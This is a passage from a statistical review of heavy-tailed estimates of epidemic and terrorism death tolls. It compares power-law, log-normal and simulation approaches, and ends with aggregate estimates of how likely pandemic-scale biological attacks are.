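Switching from deaths to shares of world population multiplies the yearly average by about 17, and two medieval plagues then account for four-fifths of it. The shape of the tail hardly changes, because the tail index describes only how unequal the epidemics are in size. Corral's power-law fit gives an index of 0.34 for deaths and 0.35 for shares. Corral doubts that rescaling is right. He asks why the Plague of Athens should be scaled by world population rather than that of Greece, and why deaths should grow in exact proportion to population.

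### Cirillo and Taleb's extreme-value fit

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with maxima and with values above a high threshold. The Netherlands used it to decide how high to build its dykes. Cirillo and Taleb applied it to epidemics.

They first accounted for the limit that world population sets on an epidemic's death toll. They used a logarithmic transformation that makes a toll equal to the world population infinite and leaves ordinary tolls almost unchanged. By Corral's calculation, it raises even the Black Death's toll only from 137.5 to 138.7 million, so it has practically no effect on the fitted index. It matters later, for converting the fitted curve back into an average toll.

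To choose a floor, they next plotted the average amount by which larger tolls exceed each candidate, since in a power-law tail this average should rise in a straight line as the floor rises. Based on this plot and some goodness-of-fit tests, they chose a floor of about 200,000 deaths, with 25 of the 72 epidemics above it. They then fitted the generalized Pareto distribution, which Reich and Porter also used for terrorism, to those 25 and estimated its shape parameter ξ, the inverse of the tail index, at 1.62, with a standard error of 0.52.

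That standard error is large. The average becomes infinite when ξ reaches 1, which is only 1.2 standard errors below the estimate. A conventional 95% interval for ξ runs from about 0.6 to 2.6, which corresponds to a tail index between 0.4 and 1.7. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data might make the average finite.

Cirillo and Taleb prefer the infinite average because of two graphs. One tracks the largest toll's share of all deaths as epidemics are added in chronological order. This share should shrink towards zero if the average is finite. The Black Death made up 65% of all deaths when it entered as the eleventh epidemic, and 61 epidemics later it still makes up 39%. The other graph shows the estimate of ξ for every possible floor, and most are above 1. Since the world population caps every toll, they call the infinite average "apparent". They conclude that nobody should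 trust the average of the recorded tolls.

They also tested whether bad data could have produced the result. They made 10,000 copies of the list, changing each toll at random by up to 20%, and ξ stayed above 1 in every copy. They then removed between one and seven epidemics at random, 10,000 times, and got much the same result.

Both tests are milder than the problems they represent. The range for the 1918 influenza toll extends 71% either side of its midpoint, compared with 20% in the test. Random errors in separate tolls also tend to cancel out, but errors from a shared tendency to exaggerate old plagues would not. Corral points out that deleting entries to test the effect of missing epidemics cannot correct a list that was biased towards large events from the start.

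### The log-normal as a rival

Corral, a physicist in Barcelona, published his first objection, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, in July 2020 and the longer paper that November. He used the same 72 tolls but chose the floor differently, trying 50 candidates in each tenfold range and keeping the lowest one at which the fit passed a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a p-value above 0.20.

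By that rule, a log-normal can start at 1,000 deaths and cover the whole list, with a p-value of 0.94, while a power law has to start at about 33,000 deaths and leave out the 29 smallest epidemics. Corral got similar curves when he repeated the exercise on the 50 epidemics between 1485 and 2000, the most evenly recorded period. That period excludes the Black Death, so the result does not depend on its very large and uncertain toll.

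Corral's power law has a tail index of 0.34, which seems to make the tail far heavier than Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62. Most of the difference comes from the choice of curve. On logarithmic axes, a plain power law is a straight line from the floor upwards, while the generalized Pareto distribution that Cirillo and Taleb used can start out flatter and straighten later. The plain power law gives a different tail index at every floor. In the table below, the rows for 33,100 and 364,000 deaths are Corral's, and the others apply the same formula to Cirillo and Taleb's list.

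| Floor (deaths) | Epidemics at or above it | Tail index of a plain power law | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33,100 | 43 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| 200,000 | 25 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 364,000 | 21 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 1 million | 18 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| 10 million | 6 | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 18.5 million | 5 | 1.03 | 0.46 |

With a floor of one million deaths, the plain power-law fit agrees with Cirillo and Taleb. The fitted index rises steadily with the floor, which Corral reads as a sign of a log-normal, whose curve keeps bending downwards. For floors up to about a million deaths, the rise is good evidence against a plain power law. For higher floors, the standard errors are so large that an index fixed at 0.62 fits every row.

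Epidemics missing from the record could explain part of the rise. Adding ten, with 300,000 deaths each, would raise the index at the 200,000 floor from 0.40 to 0.52. Correcting the COVID-19 toll to 14.8 million deaths has a much smaller effect, changing the index at the one-million floor from 0.62 to 0.60.

A power law is a limiting case of the log-normal, so the log-normal can never fit worse. Corral therefore tested whether the log-normal's additional parameter improves the fit by more than chance would. It does not for the 21 largest epidemics, but when the tail includes any smaller ones, the test rejects the power law at the 5% level.

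A supporter of the power law could reply that the 21 largest tolls are the ones that matter. To answer this, Corral drew artificial lists of 72 tolls from his fitted log-normal and ran the same test on each. In every list the power law passed for some group of the largest events, ranging from the top 3 to the top 68 and averaging 23. The 21 found in the real data is therefore what a log-normal would be expected to produce. The artificial lists also reproduced both of the graphs that had persuaded Cirillo and Taleb, including the one in which the largest toll's share of the total does not shrink to zero.

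The simulations show that these graphs cannot rule out a finite average, but they do not show that the log-normal is correct. Corral says other curves would probably fit just as well. He also gives a theoretical reason to expect a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, epidemics stay small. If it is above 1, they either die out by luck or keep growing until something stops them. Their sizes follow a power law only when R equals 1, with a tail index of one half. Real epidemics may end up near that point because people act to slow them once they grow large. Corral thinks this makes a heavy tail plausible but does not strengthen the historical evidence for it.

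### How much the choice of curve matters

The two sides' fitted curves are much closer than a reader would expect from the argument over infinite averages. The next table gives the chance, calculated from the published parameters, that an epidemic with at least 1,000 deaths reaches a given size.

| Deaths, at least | Cirillo and Taleb | Corral's log-normal | Corral's plain power law | Recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
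| 1 million | 22% | 21% | 18% | 18 of 72 (25%) |
| 10 million | 6.7% | 6.8% | 8.4% | 6 of 72 (8%) |
| 100 million | 1.7% | 1.6% | 3.8% | 1 of 72 (1.4%) |
| 1 billion | 0.4% | 0.25% | 1.7% | 0 |

Cirillo and Taleb's curve and the log-normal give nearly the same probabilities for tolls up to 100 million deaths. At a billion deaths, seven times the midpoint toll of the Black Death, they differ by a factor of about 1.5. The plain power law differs more from both, but neither side recommends it as the best description of the data.

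The log-normal has a finite average, but it still needs a cap almost as much as the power law does. More than half of its expected deaths come from tolls larger than the present world population, which are impossible. Corral calculated that, under his log-normal, an epidemic that has already killed a million people will kill over 100 million on average. He thought this exaggerated, since the 18 epidemics of that size on the list averaged about 20 million deaths.

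In *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) Corral went further and argued that calculating an average toll from these data is pointless, because the result reflects the chosen model. The candidate curves differ noticeably only at tolls so large that a list of 72 epidemics is unlikely to include one. He put the chance of such a list including a toll above a billion at about 1%. That is too low, because he started the power law at 1,000 deaths, which predicts far fewer large epidemics than the list contains. The chance is about 24% with Cirillo and Taleb's fit and about 17% with Corral's own log-normal. His conclusion still holds for those two curves, because under both the list would probably have no billion-death epidemic, so the lack of one does little to distinguish them. It is weaker for his plain power law, which gives a 71% chance of at least one such epidemic, so the absence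 of any counts mildly against that curve.

The 2024 paper cites no reply from Cirillo and Taleb. The statistical question will probably stay open until someone compiles a better list of epidemics, which Corral wants epidemiologists and historians to do. The two sides have fairly similar views on policy. Cirillo and Taleb want governments to plan for extremes and ignore reassuring averages. Corral accepts that a power law is the more cautious assumption for managing risk, but adds that medieval epidemics spread differently from modern ones and met weaker defences, so any curve fitted to them has limited use today.

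### Deaths per year since 1600

Marani and colleagues avoided the cap by dividing each epidemic's deaths by the world population at its start and by its duration in years. The result, which they call intensity, is a rate, so it has no fixed maximum. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per 1,000 people per year, and COVID-19 had 0.33 over its first 72 weeks.

Their dataset contains 476 epidemics since 1600. They fitted the curve to only the 395 that occurred by 1945, because vaccines and effective treatments cut short many later ones. They also excluded diseases that were still active, among them HIV/AIDS, malaria and COVID-19. They knew the number of deaths for 182 of the 395. For another 108 they knew only that fewer than 10,000 people died, and for the remaining 105 they knew only the dates. This treats small epidemics more carefully than Cirillo and Taleb did, because outbreaks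 with no recorded toll still count towards the total number of epidemics.

They fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to epidemics with an intensity above 0.001 deaths per 1,000 people per year, or about 8,000 deaths a year in today's population. The fitted curve bends at low intensities and becomes a power law with a tail index of 0.71 above roughly 0.03 per 1,000, or 240,000 deaths a year today. The fit changed little when they randomly varied each intensity by up to 50%.

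This is close to Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, even though the dataset leaves out the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and HIV/AIDS. The agreement is some support for a very heavy tail, but one estimate is for a rate of deaths and the other is for a total. An epidemic that kills slowly for decades can have a huge toll and a low intensity, and the paper does not model duration, which is needed to convert one into the other.

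To get yearly probabilities, Marani and colleagues combined the curve with the number of epidemics in each year. If one epidemic has a chance p of reaching some intensity, the chance that at least one of n epidemics reaches it is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Their fitted curve gives a p of about 0.35% for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza. With three epidemics a year, the formula gives 1.05% a year, close to their estimate of one such event every 91 years for the period around 1918. For 2000–2019 they estimated one every 400 years, which implies about two epidemics every three years. The whole difference comes from the number of epidemics a year, because they assume the shape of the curve has not changed in four centuries.

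On these figures, an epidemic as intense as COVID-19 would occur about once in 59 years, a chance of about 1.7% a year. The paper's better-known estimate, a 38% chance of experiencing a pandemic similar to COVID-19 in a lifetime, is for a pandemic eight times as intense, on the assumption that lockdowns and other measures prevented most of the deaths COVID-19 would otherwise have caused. At COVID-19's actual intensity, the same 100-year calculation gives 82%.

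These probabilities are less certain than they look. The 95% interval for the return time of an epidemic like 1918 is 332 to 489 years, but it accounts only for errors in the recorded tolls and durations. It doesn't account for the possibility that the curve has changed since 1945, or that it has the wrong shape beyond the worst epidemic in the data. Better surveillance may also bias the recent figures upwards. If modern records include small outbreaks that earlier ones would have missed, the calculation gives each additional outbreak the same 0.35% chance of becoming another 1918.

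The journal published a *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* in 2023. The probabilities here are from the original paper, so anyone planning to use them should check the corrected version.

An earlier conference abstract by Marani and colleagues estimates that a pandemic killing most of humanity now has an average recurrence time of less than 12,000 years, assuming that a vaccine or treatment takes a year to arrive. Such a pandemic would be around a hundred times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in the data, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the assumption that the fitted line stays straight beyond that point.

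### From the curve to expected losses

In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated the monetary cost of pandemic risk by multiplying the frequency and severity of pandemics by the losses in lives, economic output and education that pandemics of different sizes cause. Their slides, *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness* (2022), start from data that Marani and colleagues collected. Estimating how often rare events occur requires a long record, but they warn in the slides that frequencies change over such a period, for example because of antibiotics.

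Glennerster and colleagues put the expected cost of future pandemics at nearly $18 trillion in present value, or over $700 billion a year (the slides give $800 billion). They use the estimate to argue for building vaccine capacity in advance, at $60 billion up front and $5 billion a year afterwards. This would be enough to vaccinate 70% of the world within six months, and they calculate that it would be worth over $500 billion more than waiting until a pandemic arrives. Errors in the yearly probabilities would directly affect these estimates.

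### Simulating epidemics that have not happened

Madhav and colleagues simulated epidemics instead of fitting a curve to historical data, much as insurers simulate hurricanes and earthquakes. Their model draws each epidemic's starting conditions from probability distributions based partly on past outbreaks. It then simulates the spread between places, accounting for travel, population vulnerability, medical technology and attempts at control. The researchers ran 100,000 versions of the coming year.

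In the simulations, respiratory pandemics killed an average of 2.5 million people a year, and haemorrhagic fevers such as Ebola killed 26,000. Influenza caused nearly twice as many of the respiratory deaths as coronaviruses did. A pandemic with the death toll of COVID-19 had a 2–3% chance of occurring each year, or once every 33 to 50 years on average.

The Center for Global Development, a think tank that published an earlier version of the work, puts the chance of a respiratory pandemic with about ten million deaths at 4.2% a year, or 35% over ten years and 66% over 25. The annual figure is higher than the 2–3% for another COVID-19, so Madhav and colleagues presumably put COVID-19's toll well above ten million.

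If every pandemic of at least ten million deaths killed exactly ten million people, such pandemics would account for only 420,000 of the average 2.5 million deaths a year. Smaller epidemics could hardly make up the difference, so most of the expected deaths must come from pandemics that kill far more than ten million people. If pandemics of at least ten million deaths account for nearly all of the 2.5 million, they kill close to 60 million people each on average.

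The simulated average matches the 2.5 million deaths a year from the rescaled historical list only by coincidence. Most of the historical figure comes from plague, and Madhav and colleagues left out bacterial diseases because treatments exist. A fairer comparison uses the rescaled list from 1899 onwards, without HIV/AIDS and with COVID-19 at 14.8 million deaths. That gives about 1.9 million deaths a year, which is reasonably close to the simulated average, though 85% of those deaths come from the 1918 influenza.

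Madhav and colleagues' confidence intervals for the exceedance probabilities are usually 5–20% of the estimate and widen to 40% or more for the largest pandemics, but these intervals reflect only the uncertainty from sampling simulated years. They give no interval for the average, to avoid false precision. In a massive pandemic, governments might react more forcefully than the model assumes, or society might collapse. Madhav and colleagues call their estimates a lower bound because the estimates omit many kinds of disease, as well as laboratory accidents and deliberate releases. The 2.5 million is therefore a baseline for natural epidemics, and any risk from attacks would have to be added to it.

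They argue for simulation partly because a short record usually makes a heavy tail look lighter than it is. They fitted a distribution to the sizes of outbreaks that began with animal viruses infecting people, first for 1970–95, then up to 2010, then up to 2020. The fitted tail grew heavier with each extension. They suspect both that the longer record better reflected the true distribution and that outbreaks were getting worse.

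Grilo (2024), in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a forum post that was not peer-reviewed, fitted power laws to annual epidemic deaths as a share of world population and reported the opposite trend, with this share tending to fall over time. Both findings can be true if outbreaks have become more frequent while medicine and sanitation have made most of them less deadly. Grilo's fit still concentrates the harm in large epidemics, with 94% of expected deaths coming from those that kill at least 0.1% of humanity in a year, now about eight million people.

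The two yearly chances of an event like COVID-19 in the table below are close, but Marani and colleagues' figure is for the rate at which people died, and Madhav and colleagues' is for the total number of deaths.

| Study | Data | Unit | Shape of the tail | Expected loss per year | Yearly chance of an event like COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb | 72 epidemics, 429 BC to 2020 | Deaths per epidemic | Power law above 200,000 deaths, tail index 0.62 | — | — |
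| Corral | The same 72 | Deaths per epidemic | Log-normal fits all 72; power law not rejected for the largest 21 | — | — |
| Marani and colleagues | 395 epidemics, 1600 to 1945 | Deaths per year, as a share of world population | Power law at high intensities, tail index 0.71 | — | 1.7%, as first published |
| Glennerster and colleagues | Marani and colleagues' data as the starting point | Lives, output and education, in dollars | — | Over $700 billion | — |
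| Madhav and colleagues | 100,000 simulated years | Deaths caused directly by the disease | Strongly skewed, from simulation | 2.5 million deaths from respiratory pandemics, 26,000 from haemorrhagic fevers | 2–3% |

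## Turning a fitted tail into an expected number of deaths

A fitted curve gives the chance of an event of each size. The expected toll is the sum of each size multiplied by its chance, including sizes that no event has reached. For terrorist attacks, the expected toll is modest and depends on the curve's exponent. For epidemics, it runs to millions and depends heavily on the largest toll the analyst thinks possible.

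### Why the average of past events is usually too low

Averaging the recorded events usually underestimates the expected number of deaths per attack when the distribution has a heavy tail. A power law with a minimum of 10 deaths and a tail index of 1.4 has a mean of 35. Suppose ten attacks are spread evenly across this distribution, one at the median of each tenth. They kill 85, 39, 27, 21, 18, 15, 14, 12, 11 and 10 people, an average of 25. Nearly all of the shortfall comes from the deadliest tenth, where attacks kill 181 people on average but the median attack kills only 85.

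Most lists of attacks have an average death toll below the true mean. A few include a giant attack and overshoot it, so across many lists the averages would equal the true mean on average. As a list grows, the chance that its average is below the true mean approaches 1/a, where a is the tail index. That limit is 71% at a tail index of 1.4 and 91% at 1.1.

*What You See and What You Don't See* (Taleb, 2020) uses "hidden tail" for the part of a distribution beyond the largest recorded event. For a power law, the chance that the next event beats the record after n events is 1/n on average, whatever the tail index, but the hidden tail's share of the mean toll depends on the index. After 1,000 attacks, that share averages about 12% at an index of 1.4, 28% at 1.21 and 51% at 1.1.

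Collecting more data improves an estimate of the mean very slowly. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) report in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that when the tail index is about 1.13, an average needs 10^14 observations to be as reliable as an average of 30 observations from a bell curve. That tail index corresponds to the rule that 20% of cases account for 80% of the total.

A mean calculated from a fitted curve is more stable than a plain average. Adding 9/11 to the 994 other attacks with at least ten deaths raises their plain average by nearly three deaths, but it raises the fitted mean only from 35.0 to 35.6, because the tail index barely changes. However, the fitted mean depends on the curve being right beyond the data.

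### How far the exponent moves the terrorism estimate

The mean of a power law is a × floor / (a − 1), where a is the density exponent minus 1, so the mean changes fastest when a is close to 1. Clauset and Woodard estimated the density exponent at 2.4 ± 0.1, which gives a mean of 35 deaths with a floor of 10. Raising the exponent by one standard error lowers the mean to 30, and lowering it by one raises the mean to 43. The heavier tail, with a density exponent of 2.21, came from the 15% of their resampled lists where the fitted floor was 4 or 5 deaths.

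The next table uses a floor of 10 deaths for every exponent. This is a fair comparison even for 2.21, whose power law starts at 5 deaths, because attacks that kill at least 10 still follow a power law with the same exponent.

| Density exponent | Tail index a | Mean toll | Chance that an attack kills at least a million | Share of expected deaths from such attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.5 | 30 | 1 in 32 million | 0.3% |
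| 2.4 | 1.4 | 35 | 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| 2.3 | 1.3 | 43 | 1 in 3.2 million | 3% |
| 2.21 | 1.21 | 58 | 1 in 1.1 million | 9% |

Lowering the exponent from 2.4 to 2.21 raises the mean by about two-thirds but makes a million-death attack about nine times as likely. The effect on the likelihood is larger because an error in the exponent compounds with every tenfold increase in deaths, and a million deaths is five such increases above the floor.

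The record has about 25 attacks a year with at least ten deaths, so the expected toll is roughly 870 deaths a year with an exponent of 2.4 and 1,430 with 2.21. Attacks that kill at least a million people contribute about 9 of those deaths in the first case and 130 in the second. With either exponent, most of the expected deaths under a curve fitted to past terrorism come from attacks far smaller than a pandemic.

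### Why the cap matters when the tail index is below 1

Epidemics have a tail index below 1 on the power-law fits, and the formula for the mean then fails. A cap restores a finite answer, because the exceedance probability then adds up only as far as the cap:

mean = floor + floor^a × (cap^(1−a) − floor^(1−a)) / (1 − a)

If a is above 1, the exponent 1 − a is negative, so the term with the cap shrinks towards zero as the cap rises. The usual formula remains, and the exact cap hardly matters. If a is below 1, the same term grows without limit and soon dwarfs the others, which leaves

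mean ≈ floor^a × cap^(1−a) / (1 − a)

The mean is therefore proportional to the cap raised to the power 1 − a. At a = 0.6, raising the cap from 100 million deaths to 8 billion multiplies the mean by 80^0.4, or about 5.8. No historical data help in choosing the cap, because the deadliest epidemic on the list killed about 137.5 million people.

The formula above counts any toll beyond the cap as equal to the cap. An analyst could instead leave such tolls out altogether, or squeeze them smoothly into the space just below it. With a floor of 1,000 deaths and a = 0.6, the means are:

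| Treatment of tolls beyond the cap | Cap of 100 million | Cap of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 149,000 | 864,000 |
| Squeeze them in below the cap | 220,000 | 1.28 million |
| Count them as equal to the cap | 249,000 | 1.44 million |

The treatment changes the answer by a factor of up to 1.7, much less than the cap itself does. Even in the top row, about 60% of the expected deaths come from epidemics within a factor of ten of the cap, which means epidemics that kill at least 800 million people if the cap is 8 billion.

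Insurers face the same problem when a policy limit or the value of a building bounds a loss. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) describes the first treatment, which statisticians call upper truncation, and a test for it that checks whether the data contradict an unlimited power law. A limit sometimes shows up as a bend in the tail among the few largest losses. The test is of little use for epidemics, because the Black Death's toll is under 2% of the present world population and any bend would appear at much larger tolls.

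In *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, Chen and Wang (2024) warn that many standard results fail or even reverse when the mean is infinite, and they urge great caution when an analyst cannot rule that case out. For example, a longer record brings the average closer to the true mean when that mean is finite, but at a = 0.6, a record ten times as long typically has an average about 4.6 times as high, until the tolls approach the cap.

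### The shadow mean

Cirillo and Taleb handle the cap with a method from Taleb and Cirillo (2015), *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*. Their argument is that data far below a distant limit look just like data with no limit, so a fit to them can suggest an infinite mean that cannot exist. The logarithmic transformation they applied before fitting therefore turns each toll Y into a "dual" value with no upper limit:

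dual value = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

Here L is the smallest toll considered and H is the cap, set at the 2020 world population of 7.7 billion. The conversion raises a toll of one million by only 65 deaths, but it turns a toll of half the world population into 5.3 billion and a toll of 90% into 17.7 billion. Unlike plain truncation, it has no sudden cut-off, so extreme value theory can be applied to the converted tolls, called dual values. The fitted curve is then converted back into real tolls, and its mean is called the "shadow mean" because the data do not show it directly.

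They report a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths for epidemics above their threshold of 200,000 deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. When they include smaller epidemics, the shadow mean is 7 million and the recorded average is 4.9 million.

These figures look too low for the fitted curve. With the published shape (1.62) and scale (about 1.17 million), the shadow mean above the floor is about 57 million, of which roughly 40 million comes from epidemics that kill more than a billion people. The mean for all epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths is then about 20 million. The paper's formula does give the published 20.1 million if the scale has already been reduced because only 34.7% of the epidemics exceed the floor. In that case, 20.1 million is the average for all epidemics, and the paper appears to apply the 34.7% a second time to reach 7 million. If so, the shadow mean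 is about four times the recorded average, rather than one and a half times. This strengthens the paper's point that the recorded average is too low, but it also makes the estimate depend more on epidemics that have never happened.

The shape parameter is uncertain. With the scale unchanged, raising the shape by one standard error increases the 57 million estimate to about 150 million, and lowering it by one standard error reduces the estimate to about 14 million, practically the same as the recorded average.

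The cap is also open to dispute, because a disease would probably stop well before it killed the whole world population, as people changed their behaviour or became immune. A cap of one billion lowers the estimate from 57 million to 25 million. The smooth conversion is a mathematical convenience, and no recorded event tests its shape near the cap. If we instead leave out tolls above 7.7 billion, the estimate is 39 million, and if we count them as 7.7 billion, it is 64 million.

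Another objection, from the epidemiologist John Ioannidis and two co-authors, is that selecting large events biased the analysis, since tens of millions of outbreaks with a couple of deaths must have happened. Taleb and colleagues replied that extreme value theory is meant for studying extremes, and that random selections of 30 of the 72 epidemics gave similar tail indices. Their reply is sound for the tail, but the objection matters for an average toll. Adding ten million outbreaks with two deaths each would cut the average from 4.9 million to 37, while raising total deaths by only 6%. An average toll is therefore meaningless without the smallest event it covers and the number of such events a year.

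Taleb and his co-authors call variables with a tail index of 1 or less "simply not forecastable" and would rather base decisions on the tail index and precaution than on averages. But a government comparing the costs of two safeguards still needs some number, and an advantage of the shadow mean is that its cap is explicit.

### Severity curves for a man-made epidemic

In a report for GovAI, an AI governance non-profit, Righetti uses natural epidemics as a proxy to estimate the average death toll of an attack that causes an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths. He acknowledges that attackers might choose the easiest attack instead of the most severe one, but argues that deliberate intent also makes the mildest outcomes less likely.

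Righetti compared three published sources. Marani and colleagues' curve gives an average of 2.2 million deaths per year of an epidemic. Glennerster and colleagues' version gives 1.5 million, partly because they used only modern data and cut off the tail at a billion deaths. Righetti assumed that an epidemic lasts two years, which roughly doubles both figures. The third source, a 2016 study of twentieth-century influenza pandemics by Fan and colleagues, gives about 20 million deaths per event. He also plotted the answers of biosecurity experts and of superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events. They had seen other estimates first, so he treats their answers as a check rather than independent evidence.

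Without the Fan study, most of the curves average between 1 million and 4.5 million deaths. When he excludes epidemics that kill more than 100 million people, the averages fall to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. If the same curves are lowest and highest in both ranges, epidemics above 100 million deaths account for about 60% of expected deaths on the lowest curve and 75% on the highest.

This large share comes from very unlikely events. Each adds at least 100 million deaths, so the drop from 4.5 million to 1.1 million implies a chance of at most 3.4% per epidemic, and the drop from 1 million to 0.4 million implies at most 0.6%. The forecasters, especially the experts, thought such events far less likely than Marani and colleagues' data suggest. Righetti wonders whether they see an epidemic of that size as harder to cause deliberately.

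His own central estimate is 2.5 million deaths, with a 90% range from 0.1 million to 10 million. He based the lower end on Ebola's death toll and the upper end on something slightly smaller than COVID-19. He describes the underlying distribution as a power law whose tail thins after about a million deaths. A log-normal with the same 90% range has a mean of 2.7 million, close to his central estimate. Under that log-normal, epidemics that kill more than 100 million people account for only about 3% of expected deaths.

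### What changes with a log-normal

Righetti warned his reviewers that a log-normal can easily miss the tail or exaggerate it. In his example, an epidemic kills 1.4 million people on average, with two-thirds of that average coming from a 10% chance of 10 million deaths. (The appendix lists the other outcomes as 10,000 and 100,000 deaths, but the stated average fits 100,000 and one million.) A log-normal spanning 100,000 to one million deaths leaves out the worst case and gives an average of 0.4 million. One spanning 100,000 to 10 million gives 2.7 million, and cutting that curve off at 10 million lowers the average to 1.7 million. He also suggests a cruder check without a curve, multiplying the worst case by its probability. Here 10% of 10 million is one million, reasonably close to 1.4 million.

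The table applies the same comparison to the fitted curves. The terrorism rows cover attacks with at least 10 deaths. The natural-epidemic rows cover epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths and leave out any toll larger than the world population. The log-normal curve for natural epidemics is Corral's.

| Curve | Mean toll | Share of expected deaths from events above 1 million | Share from events above 100 million |
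|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorism, power law, exponent 2.4 | 35 | 1% | 0.2% |
| Terrorism, power law, exponent 2.21 | 58 | 9% | 3% |
| Terrorism, log-normal | 30 | 0.002% | practically none |
| Natural epidemics, generalized Pareto | 14 million | 99% | about 85% |
| Natural epidemics, log-normal | 12 million | 99% | about 80% |
| Man-made epidemic, log-normal over the 0.1–10 million range | 2.7 million | 92% | 3% |

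For terrorism, the three curves give nearly the same mean, but the share of expected deaths from million-death attacks varies between them by a factor of several thousand. Any of the curves can therefore be used to estimate expected deaths from attacks like those on record, but they can't establish how much harm lies in attacks that kill a million.

For natural epidemics, the choice of curve makes little difference once both have the same cap. The two means are within about a fifth of each other, and under either curve epidemics above 100 million deaths account for most of the expected deaths. The argument over infinite means therefore matters less for expected harm than it seems to. Under a log-normal, too, the average of past events is misleading. Taleb and colleagues give an example in which 85% of observations fall below the mean and half fall below 13% of it.

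In every epidemic row, epidemics that kill more than a million people account for over 90% of the expected deaths, so that conclusion does not depend on the choice of curve. The share from epidemics that kill more than 100 million ranges from 3% to about 85%, and it depends mainly on the width of the distribution rather than on whether it is a power law or a log-normal. The log-normal fitted to 2,500 years of epidemics has a σ of about 3.6, while the one that matches Righetti's range has a σ of 1.4. Keeping the second log-normal's median at one million deaths and widening its σ to 2 stretches the 90% range to between about 40,000 and 27 million deaths. The mean then rises from 2.7 million to 7.4 million, and the share from epidemics above 100 million rises from 3% to 38%.

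## Whether the record of attacks says anything about pandemic-scale attacks

Past attacks provide very little evidence about how often a pandemic-scale attack will happen. Biological attacks have been too rare, and have killed too few people, for anyone to fit a tail to their death tolls. There have been enough terrorist attacks of all kinds to fit one, but the fitted curves put most of the expected deaths far below pandemic scale. The claim that most of the harm lies at pandemic scale therefore needs support from outside the terrorism data, and contagion provides it by letting a death toll keep growing after the attack is over.

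### The record of biological attacks

The research centre behind the Global Terrorism Database also keeps a list of attacks and plots by non-state groups and individuals involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, counts 593 such events between 1990 and 2024, of which 284 were attacks or attempted attacks. Only 28 of those used a biological agent. Since 2011, every biological attack on the list has used a toxin, a poison that a living thing produces. Toxins do not spread from person to person, so none of those attacks could have started an epidemic.

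*A Descriptive Analysis of the Use of Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Weapons* (Tin, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) counts 123 biological events in the same database up to 2020, with 19 deaths and 59 injuries. This count is much larger than 28 because it includes plots that never became attacks. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses a different compilation, which separates bioterrorism from biocrimes, which have no political motive. Many of the compilation's entries are hoaxes and threats.

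| Source | Period | What it counts | Number | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder | 1990–2024 | Biological attacks and attempts | 28 | — |
| Tin and colleagues | 1990–2020 | Biological events, including plots | 123 | 19 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1972–2014 | Bioterrorism incidents | 42 | 5 |
| Millett and Snyder-Beattie | 1990–2015 | Biocrimes | 24 | 1 |

All five bioterrorism deaths in the compilation came from letters mailed in the United States in 2001, which infected 17 people. This is the deadliest biological attack on record by an individual or small group.

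The formula for the tail index uses only attacks that caused deaths, and Millett and Snyder-Beattie list two, which killed five people and one person. With a floor of one death, the formula gives an index of 1.24 with a standard error of about 0.9, so the data are compatible with almost any tail. If one more attack killed a million people, the estimate would fall to 0.19. The exponent that Clauset, Young and Gleditsch published for chemical and biological attacks can't be used instead, because it depends mostly on the Tokyo subway attack, which was chemical.

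Public lists also miss plots that stayed secret. Binder's team used only open sources, and thinks that failed and abandoned plots may reveal more about terrorists' abilities than successful attacks do. The database has 32 known abandoned plots, and the plotters in 12 of them went on to plan an attack with conventional weapons.

Attacks by states have been deadlier. Millett and Snyder-Beattie found 18 cases of use or possible use between 1915 and 2000, most of them before the 1972 treaty that bans biological weapons. Japan's attacks on Chinese towns caused an average of 330 casualties each, and one started a regional outbreak that killed an estimated 30,000 people. That exceeds the 10,000 deaths that Righetti's GovAI model uses as its threshold for take-off. A deliberate release has therefore probably caused an epidemic before, but an army carried it out in wartime, and the death toll was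 only about 3% of the pandemic-scale threshold.

### Extending the terrorism curve

We can estimate the yearly chance of a pandemic-scale attack from general terrorism data, though this means extending the curve to death tolls hundreds of times higher than that of the deadliest attack on record. If there are 2,000 deadly attacks a year and 8.3% of them kill at least ten people, the floor for the curve, then 166 attacks a year are above the floor. With a tail index of 1.4, the yearly chances are as follows.

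| Deaths, at least | Chance for one attack above the floor | Chance in a year | Share of expected deaths from attacks this large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 630 | 23% | 16% |
| 10,000 | 1 in 16,000 | 1% | 6% |
| 100,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 2,400 | 2.5% |
| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 60,000 | 1% |

The expected toll is about 5,800 deaths a year, of which 58 come from attacks that kill at least a million people. The heavier tail, with an exponent of 2.21, raises the yearly chance of a million-death attack only to about 1 in 6,800.

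The terrorism curve gives about a 1% chance each year of an attack that kills at least 10,000 people, which is higher than Righetti's baseline of 0.15% for an attack that becomes an epidemic of that size. But those attacks kill an average of only 35,000 people on the terrorism curve, compared with 2.5 million in Righetti's model. Multiplying each chance by its average toll gives about 370 expected deaths a year on the terrorism curve and 3,750 in Righetti's model.

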